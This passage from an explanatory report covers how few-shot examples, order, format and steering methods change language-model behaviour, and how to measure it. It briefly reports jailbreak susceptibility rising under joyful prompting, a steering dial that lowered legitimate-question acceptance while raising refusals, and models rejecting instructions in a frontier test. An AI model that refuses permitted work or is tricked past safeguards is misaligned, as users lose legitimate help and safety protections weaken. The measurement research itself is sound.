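This small table of invented scores shows the difference.

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | SD across orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 80 | 84 | 82 | 2.0 |
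| Set B | 86 | 82 | 84 | 2.0 |
| Set C | 78 | 80 | 82 | 2.0 |
| SD across sets | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | |

Order sensitivity is the average of the last column, 2.0 points, and selection sensitivity is the average of the bottom row, about 2.4 points.

Li and colleagues tested 15 models on classification, mathematics and general knowledge, with 8 to 28 examples per prompt. The next table gives their results for five of the models as fractions, so 0.028 means 2.8 percentage points.

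| Model | Order | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.028 | 0.039 |
| DeepSeek distilled 7B | 0.029 | 0.028 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.016 | 0.026 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.023 | 0.020 |

On average across the study, results were only about 14% more sensitive to which examples were chosen than to their order. The choice of examples mattered more in tasks where the model had to write out an answer, such as mathematics, than in classification. Larger models usually varied less, but Llama 3 8B varied more than the smaller models in its family.

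These effects are much smaller than the early ones. If scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 2.8 points implies a gap of about nine points between the best and worst of ten orders, compared with the 39 points that Zhao and colleagues found across 24 orders. Some of the remaining variation is chance. If exactly one of two orders gives the right answer on 100 of the 500 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of two points, by the formula given earlier for comparing two prompts. The study did not include full-size GPT-5 or any Claude model, so it doesn't show how much order matters in the leading assistants. Chung and colleagues found that when the examples are worked solutions, order can matter more as the list grows.

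A company can choose an order by testing. Li and colleagues tried up to 128 random orders on a separate set of labelled questions and kept the best. About 250 questions were enough, and testing 16 to 32 orders found one with over 98% of the best order's accuracy in classification. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because an average order can also come close to the best. If the best order scores 85% and the average one 80%, the average order already has 94% of the best one's accuracy. The chosen orders were also specific to their task, since the best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another.

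### Earlier examples that interfere

Order matters most obviously when earlier examples teach something different from later ones. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) studied this in small transformers they trained to predict the outputs of linear and quadratic functions. Each prompt began with up to 20 examples of a linear function, switched without warning to up to 20 examples of a quadratic one, and ended with a question about the quadratic function.

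The model's error on the quadratic question increased with the number of linear examples that came first. Additional quadratic examples reduced the error, but each one helped less than the one before. The same pattern appeared when the examples switched from quadratic to linear.

Recovery also depended on training. Models trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest when the prompt switched to quadratic examples, but they did much worse on the reverse switch. Models trained on the two kinds in random order recovered least. No training prompt contained a switch, whereas ordinary text often changes subject. Rød and colleagues caution against applying their numbers to large language models.

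Some evidence suggests that interference occurs in larger models too. Rød and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Coleman and colleagues in which Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, answered questions about short stories. It answered every question correctly when each story had its own prompt, but only about 75% when eight stories had accumulated in a single prompt. Summarising the earlier stories did not help, but deleting the oldest ones kept accuracy stable.

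Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) report in *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* that Gemma 2 2B scored 7% on a format-checking task with an ordinary prompt and 85% with DEmO, a method that processes each example separately and then combines the results. On the same task, DEmO raised Llama 3.1 8B's score only from 7% to 16% and did not improve Qwen3-4B's.

Long conversations may have a similar problem. Suppose a chat already contains twenty flattering replies when the company adds its three blunt demonstrations. On the Bayesian account, the earlier replies are evidence for flattery, and three blunt examples may not outweigh them. Starting a new conversation removes that evidence.

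### Separators, label names and layout

Format is the way an example is presented, as distinct from its content. One prompt might present a review as "Review: Dull plot. Sentiment: negative" and another as "REVIEW - Dull plot | SENTIMENT - negative". FormatSpread was an early study of how format affects performance. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), it changed only the separators, capital letters and spacing, and reported how much performance varied.

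A model that chooses a label by its probability tends to favour label names that were common in its training text. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-3 to sort texts into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". They also tried 15 prompt formats for the film-review task. Some worked better than others on average, but with every format the results still varied when the examples changed.

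The wording of a prompt also changes the result. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites a comparison in which Llama-2-70B-chat's scores with the best and worst prompts differed by 45 points. It also cites an analysis of 6.5 million answers from 20 models, in which rephrasing the instruction changed which models performed best.

### How rigid marking exaggerates the effect

Cheng and colleagues' experiments with mathematics problems, described earlier, showed that marking software can record a change of layout as a change in ability. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the reported sensitivity comes from this kind of marking error. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks in 12 prompt templates. They marked most of the answers twice, once with the usual automatic rules and once with another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which judged whether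 each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

For multiple-choice questions, the usual scoring rule compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options. Because this rule ignores written replies, it can mark a model wrong when the model would have written the right answer after a phrase such as "The correct option is". On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy under this rule ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the model judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The ranking of the four open models was also more consistent with the judge, and the average correlation between templates was 0.92 instead of 0.30.

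A model judge isn't always necessary. On competition mathematics, the automatic rules already recognised equivalent expressions, and their scores were about as stable as the judge's.

Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are more robust than people had thought. The average scores support this, but the human check shows more variation in individual answers. People marked the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same for every template on 73% of the questions overall, but on only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out in the average, as in Cheng and colleagues' test.

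### Format effects in newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, alongside open ones. It altered questions from standard benchmarks in ways meant to preserve their meaning. The table shows the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with no demonstrations in the prompts. Each figure uses the most harmful change of its type, so a typical change would lower accuracy less.

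| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, split words and similar damage | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Extra quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 21.6 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

In the second row, which is the closest to a pure change of format, the commercial models lost less than two points and Llama 3.1 8B lost more than 20. Romanou and colleagues' conclusion that the commercial models are about as sensitive as the open ones therefore holds for damaged words but not for this row. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made it less stable. In a separate test, letting Claude Opus 4.5 write out its reasoning reduced the average loss from damaged words only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

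The team also calculated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variance of Y over all questions and all versions of the prompt splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question

A model that gets the same questions right in every version of the prompt has no variance within questions. Suppose a model answers four questions, getting two right in every version, one wrong in every version, and one right in half of them. The variance between questions is 0.172 and the average variance within them is 0.0625, so the prompt accounts for 27% of the total. Romanou and colleagues measured a share of about half for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They ran each version only once, so these shares also include any random variation between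 runs.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that changing the prompt made almost no difference. On 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 97.8% and 98.6% with no added instruction, with an expert persona and with a restricted answer format. GPT-5 was just as stable. These results are compatible with *Brittlebench* because this study used three clean prompts rather than damaged text, and models that get 98% right have little room to vary.

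Neither study varied demonstrations in a frontier model, but *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 did badly with a few-shot prompt when asked whether contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. With the benchmark's standard prompt, which has five or six examples, it answered "yes" 98.7% of the time and got 53.9% right. With a simpler prompt and no examples, it answered "yes" 45.5% of the time and got 92.9% right. The prompts also differ in layout, so the examples may not be the only cause. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored over 96% with the standard prompt. Simpson and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing product, but they did run and publish the test in which GPT-5.4 did well.

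### Why models favour some labels

GPT-5.4's run of "yes" answers is an example of label bias, a tendency to give some answers more often than the questions justify. Zhao and colleagues identified three causes in GPT-3. One is the preference for common words, as with "book", and the other two come from the examples in the prompt.

Majority-label bias is a model's tendency to predict whichever label appears most often in the examples. Recency bias is the tendency to predict labels that appear near the end of the prompt, and it can be the stronger of the two. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by one negative review, a GPT-3 model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

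Both biases also affect answers that don't come from a fixed list. When GPT-3 completed factual statements after four examples, half of its answers repeated one from the examples, although only a quarter should have. It overused the first example's answer by 8.5 percentage points and the last example's by 16.1. The company's prompt ends with the flat "No" to the novelist, so it would be sensible to check whether moving that example to the start makes the assistant less negative.

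Schoch and Ji report that including an equal number of examples for each label doesn't consistently improve accuracy or reduce how much results vary with the order of the examples.

### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues correct for the bias with contextual calibration, which measures it and divides it out. Suppose the prompt multiplies the score of each label v by a bias b_v that is the same for every question. The model's probability for v is then proportional to b_v · s_v, where s_v is the support the question itself gives v.

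To measure the bias, the user replaces the question with a content-free input such as "N/A". This input should support every label equally, so the resulting probabilities, c_v, are proportional to the biases alone. Dividing the probability for a real question, p_v, by c_v cancels the bias:

corrected probability of v = (p_v / c_v) / Σ_u (p_u / c_u)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the labels and makes the results add up to 1.

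Suppose a model assigns "N/A" probabilities of 0.7 for positive and 0.3 for negative, and assigns a real review 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 for positive and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for negative. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.39 and 0.61, so the answer changes from positive to negative. It changes because the model gave the review a lower probability of being positive than it gave "N/A". With two labels, the correction moves the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 70%.

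To calibrate the models, Zhao and colleagues averaged the results from three content-free inputs. Calibration raised the average accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 percentage points. Lu and colleagues also found that calibration raised accuracy, but the differences between example orders remained large.

The content-free input can have a bias of its own. In an example from *Batch Calibration* (2023), the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", they match, and the model leans towards "yes". *Batch Calibration* instead estimates the bias from the average probabilities over a batch of real, unlabelled questions. This avoids artificial inputs, but it can overcorrect if most of the questions in the batch have the same correct answer.

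Calibration needs a fixed list of labels because it compares the probability of every possible answer with a neutral starting point. For a film review, that starting point is an equal chance of positive and negative. Nobody can list every reply to "Will my sister like my poem?", and there is no reason for them all to start out equally likely. Zhao and colleagues applied a version of the method to short generated answers by correcting only the first token, since the rest of the answer usually followed from it. That wouldn't work for a paragraph of advice, because its tone can change after the first word.

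### A method for open-ended text

Saglam and Kalogerias avoid the need for a list of labels by measuring how well the model predicts the outputs in its own examples. If the prompt has conveyed the task, the model should assign those outputs a high probability. The method calculates a score between 0 and 1:

f = 0.6 · C + 0.3 · R + 0.1 · G

C is the model's average confidence in the demonstrated outputs. R is the 10th percentile of the token probabilities in those outputs, so it stays low if the model assigns some tokens very low probabilities. G is the average gain in confidence from one example to the next, with decreases counted as zero.

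The program then adjusts the prompt to raise this score without changing its text. A model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it, and the program changes these numbers slightly. It tries 8 or 16 random changes, U₁ to U_N, and combines them according to how much each one improved the score:

step = (1/N) · Σᵢ [f(X + μUᵢ) − f(X)] / μ · Uᵢ

X stands for the numbers that represent the examples, and μ sets the size of the random changes. The program adds a small multiple of the step to X and repeats this until the score stops rising, without changing the model's weights.

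Saglam and Kalogerias tested this on 12 tasks that used random strings, so the models had to rely on the examples instead of prior knowledge. Average accuracy rose from 67% to 71% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 65% to 72% for Qwen3-4B and from 45% to 48% for Gemma 2 2B, and it did not fall on any task. One of the largest gains in percentage points was on removing duplicates from a list, where Qwen3-4B improved from 70% to 85%. Contextual calibration applied to only two of the tasks, and on one of them it lowered Llama's accuracy from 69% to 60%.

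"Open-ended" here means that the model writes out its answer, but each answer still had to match a key exactly. The method might not improve tone, because it could strengthen accidental features of the company's demonstrations, such as their closing advice, along with the intended ones. It also needs access to the numbers that represent the model's input, which most commercial services don't provide, and it took up to about a minute per question.

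### Testing a prompt in several versions

Someone who tests only one version of a prompt can't tell how much of its score is due to a lucky order or layout. The following check addresses this for tasks with right and wrong answers.

1. Choose the examples and about 250 test questions, and keep both fixed. Use marking that accepts every correct form of an answer.
2. Write four layouts that a reasonable person might have used, with different separators, label names or line breaks. Shuffle the examples into five random orders.
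3. Test all 20 combinations on the same questions, which takes 5,000 replies.
4. Report the average, the standard deviation and the lowest score, along with the share of questions that the model gets right in some versions and wrong in others.
5. Compare how often the model gives each label with how often that label is correct. If one label dominates, try the prompt without examples, change the order, or calibrate if the service supplies probabilities.
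6. Repeat the check from time to time, even if the model's name stays the same. In March 2026, Simpson and colleagues found seven questions that Claude Opus 4.6 got wrong in all 70 attempts. A month later, under the same name, it got most of them right.

If the spread is wide, improving the instruction may narrow it. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), an analysis of 132,000 prompt variations, found that prompts with higher average scores were also more stable when the style changed. The more robust prompts tended to use the subject's vocabulary and state explicitly what the model should do. The link between high scores and stability is partly arithmetic, since scores close to 100% can't vary much.

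A company will normally deploy only one version of a prompt, but the spread of scores across versions still affects which prompt it should choose. Suppose prompt A scores 88% in its first version, but averages 83% over 20 versions and falls as low as 74%. Prompt B scores 86% in its first version, averages 85% and never falls below 83%. A would look better if the company tested only the first versions, but B is the safer choice if it expects to edit the prompt or change models.

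## How to measure whether examples control behaviour

A reply's bluntness or warmth can't be checked against an answer key, so a test of control has to measure both how much of the trait the reply shows and whether it still answers the question well. On SteerEval and PsySET, two benchmarks built for this purpose, examples usually worked better than a clear instruction, but often only modestly.

### What a test of control needs

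Suppose the company wants to know whether its three demonstrations stop the assistant from flattering people. It first has to define flattery precisely enough that two careful readers would agree on most replies. For instance, it could define flattery as praise that the user's message doesn't justify. It then needs test questions that don't appear among the demonstrations. Some should invite flattery, such as a request for an opinion on a weak poem. Others should present good work, because an assistant that criticises everything would pass a test made up only of weak work.

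The company should put the same questions to the assistant without steering, with the instruction alone, and with the instruction and the demonstrations. The effect of the examples is then

effect of examples = score with instruction and examples − score with instruction alone

Without the instruction-only baseline, the measured effect of the examples would include the effect of the instruction. On SteerEval, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.66 out of 4 without steering, 2.90 with an instruction and 3.35 with three examples. Moving from the instruction to the examples added only 0.45 points, about a sixth of the total 2.69-point rise.

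Each reply also needs more than one score, since a score for flattery alone would reward an assistant that answered "No" to everything. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, the paper that introduced SteerEval, therefore gave every reply three scores from 0 to 4. C measures how well the reply expresses the target trait, I how well it follows the user's request, and F how fluent it is. They combined the scores with a harmonic mean:

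H = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A reply that scores 3, 4 and 1 has an ordinary average of 2.7 but a harmonic mean of 1.9. If any score is zero, the harmonic mean counts as zero. A strong display of the trait therefore can't make up for a garbled or irrelevant answer.

The order of averaging also affects the result. Suppose one reply scores 4, 4 and 4, and another scores 0, 4 and 4. Averaging each kind of score first gives 2, 4 and 4, which have a harmonic mean of 3. Taking the harmonic mean of each reply first gives 4 and 0, which average 2. Xu and colleagues' published figures fit the second method, which is stricter when a model is inconsistent. It also suits an assistant better, because each user receives a single reply, not an average of several.

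### SteerEval: from broad intent to exact wording

SteerEval covers personality, sentiment and features of language. Within each domain it sets targets at three levels of detail, as these examples show.

| Domain | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | Autonomy | Describe choices as self-directed | Include "self-authored" |
| Sentiment | High enthusiasm | Celebrate | Include "hooray" |
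| Language features | More redundancy | Paraphrase each point at once | Include "(i.e.," |

Each level of each domain has eight targets, with 30 test questions per target. A language model wrote the questions and sample answers, and human annotators checked them. The team also had the questions reworded so they didn't hint at the target. For the few-shot prompts, the team drew three training questions at random, each with one answer that fit the target and a similar one that did not. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini scored the replies.

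The next table gives the harmonic mean, averaged over all three domains and levels. The last column is for RePS, which trains a vector on the pairs of answers and is the best of the three activation steering methods.

| Model | No steering | Instruction | Three examples | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.81 | 3.10 | 3.12 | 2.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.61 | 2.90 | 3.24 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.66 | 2.90 | 3.35 | 2.22 |

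Examples raised Llama's score in all nine combinations of domain and level, and Qwen's in eight. They made no overall difference on Gemma, whose score rose in five combinations and fell in four. The largest gain was Llama's, from 2.10 to 3.15 on exact wording in language features.

Separate scores for the trait, following the request, and fluency show where such gains came from. On broad personality targets, examples raised Llama's trait score from 2.07 to 2.88, while its score for following the request stayed at 3.98 and its fluency rose slightly.

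Activation steering matched prompting only on broad targets. On Gemma, RePS and the three-example prompt both averaged 3.02 at the broadest level. When the target was exact wording, RePS fell to 1.92 and the prompt scored 3.12. A simpler vector, the average difference between two sets of activations, fell from 3.00 to 0.09. Steering towards enthusiasm can make a reply more excited, but it does little to make the model use the word "hooray".

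Xu and colleagues also tried up to 16 examples on some targets. For broad intentions and manners of expression, the first few examples produced most of the gain, and scores levelled off after that. For exact wording, extra examples helped less and sometimes lowered the score. The team suggests that extra examples introduce accidental features, which the model copies or which interfere with the one feature that matters. A company that wants a particular phrase in every reply should therefore state it in the instruction and check for it with software.

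SteerEval tests one trait at a time in single replies, but the blunt assistant has to start with the answer, admit when it doesn't know and avoid flattery all at once. Examples that improve one of these traits may weaken another.

### PsySET: emotion and personality

A model can describe itself as joyful and still write gloomy stories. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) introduces PsySET, which tests steering in several ways. For emotions, it uses six tasks adapted from psychology: the model picks its current feeling from a list, describes that feeling in its own words, completes word fragments, recalls items from a mixed list of positive and negative words, invents a personal memory, and finishes an ambiguous story. GPT-4o labels the emotion in the open-ended replies.

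The few-shot prompts included short first-person accounts of the target emotion, and a "descriptive" prompt merged the same material into one paragraph. The table shows the best or most representative results for Llama-3.1-8B, using the strongest wording for each prompt. GPT-4o rated fluency and coherence from 1 to 5.

| Method | Open-ended replies with the target emotion | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
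| Instruction | 77.5% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Description based on examples | 84.2% | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Examples | 87.3% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Fine-tuning on emotional text | 73.5% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Activation steering, two middle layers | 74.6% | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Activation steering, all layers, high strength | 92.4% | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Examples scored almost ten points higher than the instruction, with slightly lower quality. The descriptive prompt achieved about two-thirds of that gain without separate examples, so much of the benefit seems to come from the extra detail about the emotion, which a longer instruction could also supply. The method in the final row expressed the emotion most often but produced barely coherent text, which is why a test also needs to score quality.

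On the multiple-choice task, by contrast, every prompting method in the comparison scored 100%, so the task couldn't show whether examples worked better than an instruction. The fine-tuned model picked the right emotion only 46.7% of the time, although its open-ended replies conveyed that emotion far more often. Someone who relied on these self-reports would have underrated fine-tuning and seen no reason to use examples.

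The team steered models up or down on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. Among the prompting methods, few-shot prompts produced the widest gap between introverted and extraverted writing, though activation steering in a few layers matched or beat them. But on a test of how the model would act in various situations, nearly all the replies steered towards extraversion by examples scored the maximum of 5. A real extravert would sometimes choose a quiet evening, so the examples exaggerated the trait. The company should check the spread of its scores as well as the average, to catch similar faults such as an assistant being equally blunt about a typing error and a bereavement.

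### What a change of mood did to truthfulness, privacy and bias

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also ran steered models through TrustLLM, a collection of tests for safety, truthfulness, fairness and related qualities. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B towards joy or anger, it became less likely to correct a false statement in a user's question. Joy also lowered its awareness of privacy and increased its bias on measures of stereotyping and preference. Anger made its language more toxic but had little effect on bias, and it made the model slightly better at protecting private information. The team suggests that the model disclosed less because anger made its replies shorter and led it to refuse more often.

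Most of these results come from activation steering, so they don't show that a prompt with joyful examples would do the same. Prompts did produce some of the same effects, though. Prompting for joy made the model easier to jailbreak (trick into giving answers it should refuse), and prompted models did worse on explicit ethical judgements. Prompting for openness improved privacy awareness. A test that scored only the target emotion would miss these changes, so a company that makes its assistant more cheerful should repeat its safety tests, even if the examples have nothing to do with safety.

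### Turning a trait up or down

Prompts gave only weak control over how strongly a model expressed an emotion. On Llama-3.1-8B, changing the wording from medium to strong raised the share of replies with the target emotion from 74.6% to 77.5% with an instruction, and from 84.6% to 87.3% with examples. Words such as "slightly" changed the perceived tone but not how closely the model's word choice matched the emotion. Activation steering allowed finer adjustment because its effect grew steadily with the strength of the vector, but high strengths damaged the text.

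*Steer Model beyond Assistant* adds a dial to an ordinary prompt. For each possible next token, the program calculates the model's raw score under the company's system prompt, z_company, and under a standard one, z_default. It then exaggerates the difference:

z = z_company + α · (z_company − z_default)

With α at zero, the model behaves as usual. Suppose "No" and "Great" both score 2 under the company's prompt, so they start out equally likely, while the default prompt gives them 1 and 3. Setting α to 1 changes their scores to 3 and 1, which makes "No" e², or about seven, times as likely as "Great".

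Adjusting α can produce behaviour that a prompt alone does not. When a prompt told Qwen-2.5-14B to imitate a student who was weak at mathematics, it got 91% of the problems right. Setting α to 2 cut this to 11%, but the same setting lowered its accuracy from 92.5% to 75.5% when the prompt asked for a strong student. In another test, Llama-3.1-8B had to refuse questions outside its assigned subject. Raising α from 0 to 1 increased correct refusals from 18% to 61%, but the share of legitimate questions it accepted fell from 99% to 73%. The paper describes acceptance as stable, which its figures for this model contradict. The method also doubles the computation and needs access to the raw scores.

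*DIAL* (2026), which also describes a method for setting how strongly a model follows an instruction, reports a similar trade-off. With a system prompt alone, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 71.6 out of 100 for expressing seven personas and 90.5 for coherence. At strength 1, the persona score rose to 80.1 and coherence fell to 87.2. Doubling the strength raised the persona score by only 2.6 more points and lowered coherence by another 6.6. A moderate strength is usually the better compromise, and finding it requires measuring both scores at several strengths.

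### Counting the statements needed to move a model

Another kind of test measures how much a model's answers change as its prompt includes more statements of a persona. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) told six small models to abide by a list of principles, such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work". They then asked whether the model would say other statements, the same yes-or-no test that Bigelow and colleagues later used. The statements in the prompt described an attitude without showing how to answer a user, so they were neither ordinary instructions nor demonstrations.

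The team's steerability index measures how much closer the answers get to the most extreme possible result. For k statements in the positive direction, it is

γₖ⁺ = [W(p, p⁺) − W(pₖ, p⁺)] / W(p⁺, p⁻)

Here p describes the model's answers before steering, and pₖ describes them after k statements. p⁺ describes a model that always gives the positive answer, and p⁻ one that always gives the negative answer. Each is a probability distribution, which allows for uncertainty about the model's true tendency. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to shift to match another. In this setting the index is roughly the change in the probability of a positive answer. A corresponding formula gives the index for the negative direction.

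Models were easier to steer away from most traits than towards them. Averaged over personality traits, one statement moved Llama-3-8B by 0.20 towards a trait and 0.66 away from it. The smaller Granite-7B moved by 0.07 and 0.19. Miehling and colleagues attribute such asymmetries partly to the models' starting behaviour and partly to resistance to being steered in particular directions.

Reports of an asymmetry should include the baseline, because it limits how far behaviour can shift in each direction. Suppose a model gives agreeable answers 80% of the time, and one friendly statement raises this to 95% while one hostile statement lowers it to 30%. The hostile statement has the larger index (0.50 against 0.15), but the friendly one produced more of the change available to it: 15 of 20 points (75%), against 50 of 80 (63%). For the blunt assistant, a small drop in flattery could mean either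 that the demonstrations are weak or that the assistant already flattered rarely.

Adding the two indices removes this problem. If the probability of a positive answer is p₀ before steering, p₊ after positive steering and p₋ after negative steering, the sum is

(p₊ − p₀) + (p₀ − p₋) = p₊ − p₋

The starting point cancels, so the sum is the distance between the two steered models. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* reports this sum for newer models on the same 32 traits and attitudes.

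| Model | One statement | Five statements |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.82 | 0.93 |

One statement moves these models most of the way to the maximum of 1, and five bring them close to it. The larger Qwen models need less steering. This matches the results of Miehling and colleagues, where more advanced models also moved further and levelled off sooner. Adding statements did not always help in the original study, and one of Microsoft's Phi-3 models sometimes moved backwards as more were added.

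All of these scores come from yes-or-no answers, but Miehling and colleagues also looked at some free text from Llama-3-8B. When asked whether it often started arguments, the unsteered model replied that it was an AI and did not argue with people. After one statement about ignoring other people's needs, it answered, "Yeah! I love to stir the pot". These replies agree with the scores, but a few replies from one model can't establish how well the index predicts ordinary conversation.

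### Can three examples replace fine-tuning?

The best-known claim for the power of a few examples comes from Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), who studied base models, which have had no training as assistants, in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They first compared base models with their fine-tuned versions, token by token. Given the same preceding text, the fine-tuned model's chosen token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the differences were stylistic, such as greetings, transitions and safety warnings. The team concluded that fine-tuning mainly teaches a manner of speaking, which examples might also teach.

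URIAL prompts a model with general rules for an assistant and three carefully styled demonstrations, using about 1,000 tokens in total. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the replies to 1,000 instructions from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, while its official fine-tuned version averaged 4.44. Llama-2-70B also scored higher with URIAL than its fine-tuned version (4.74 against 4.67), but the smaller Llama-2-7B scored lower (4.33 against 4.47).

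*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) reports less favourable results on MT-Bench, where each conversation consists of a question and a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each reply out of 10.

| Base model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, fine-tuned | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
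| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL won the first turn with only two models, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used, and it lost the second turn with every model. Its demonstrations each contained a single exchange, so none showed how to answer a follow-up question. Extending them to two turns raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. A company should therefore test its assistant over several turns, and include a demonstration with a follow-up question if the behaviour fades.

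Zhao and colleagues also found that part of URIAL's apparent success came from the settings used to generate text, which always selected the most probable token and discouraged repetition. With those settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn without examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Any test of steering therefore needs to use the same settings for the baseline and the steered model.

First-turn scores rose until the prompt contained 10 to 30 good demonstrations, then levelled off below those of the fine-tuned models. Moving each answer to the next question cut Llama-3.1-8B's score with six demonstrations from 7.81 to 2.13. Random labels did much less damage in Min and colleagues' classification experiments, but in open-ended replies the answer carries most of the information about what the user should receive.

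Llama-3.1-8B did better on the first turn with 3 to 30 examples in its prompt than after fine-tuning on the same examples. Fine-tuning matched the best prompt only with 2,000 or more examples. On second turns, however, fine-tuning was consistently better.

*How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024) traced some of URIAL's safety to one sentence in one demonstration: "However, I cannot assist with that request." Adding this seven-word sentence to a rival set of demonstrations written by GPT-4 raised one model's safety score by 0.52 points. An editor who tidied up the example could therefore remove a safety behaviour without noticing.

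### How far to trust a model judge

Nearly all of these scores come from language models, because people can't read tens of thousands of replies for every new prompt. Xu and colleagues had people score 432 replies for how well they expressed the target trait. The human scores correlated with the model judge's at 0.96 for exact wording but 0.81 for broad intentions. A company would want closer agreement on broad traits such as candour, because software can't check them. People scored only the trait, so their scores don't validate the judge's marks for fluency or for following the request.

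Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about which of two replies was better 87.8% of the time. In PsySET, people ranked the steering methods in much the same order as GPT-4o but gave different absolute scores. Model judges are therefore better for comparing two prompts than for measuring an exact rate, such as how often an assistant flatters users.

A company can correct a judge's count if it has people label a sample of the same kind of replies. Let s be the share of flattering replies that the judge catches, and f the share of plain replies that it wrongly flags. The true rate of flattery is then approximately

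true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

If the judge catches 90% of flattering replies, wrongly flags 10% of plain ones, and reports flattery in 26% of all replies, the true rate is (0.26 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 20%. The same errors shrink the measured difference between two prompts to 80% of its true size. This correction assumes that the judge catches flattery and wrongly flags plain replies at the same rates for both prompts. That may fail if the examples produce dry, ironic flattery that the judge misses, so the human-labelled sample should include replies from every version of the prompt.

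A forced choice is also easier for a judge to apply consistently than a score for "how conservative" a text sounds. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) gave GPT-4 each statement with two opposing views and asked which view the statement was more likely to support. For flattery, the company could show the judge replies from two prompts in random order and ask which contains more unearned praise. It would still need separate scores for accuracy and tact, since the less flattering reply may simply be ruder.

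### Tests on frontier models

The models in SteerEval and PsySET are small by the standards of 2026. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) tested six larger ones, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3.7-Max, steering them with instructions instead of demonstrations. Each of the 340 test items had a plain version and a steered one, so each model served as its own baseline.

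The models differed most when the steering conflicted with their training. One set of prompts told them to keep ethical considerations out of their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 did the task but objected to the instruction in 17% of cases, and rejected the instruction outright in 8%. GPT-5 objected in 5% and rejected it in 16%. Gemini resisted once in 100 cases, and the other three models never did. Scoring only whether the trait appeared would give an open objection, a refusal and a failed attempt the same result.

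All six models judged every reply without knowing which model had written it, and the study excluded each model's verdicts on its own replies. It measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.90 on whether a model had resisted the instruction, but 0.41 on which of three kinds of compliance a reply showed. This suggests that judges from different companies can agree less when the difference is subtle.

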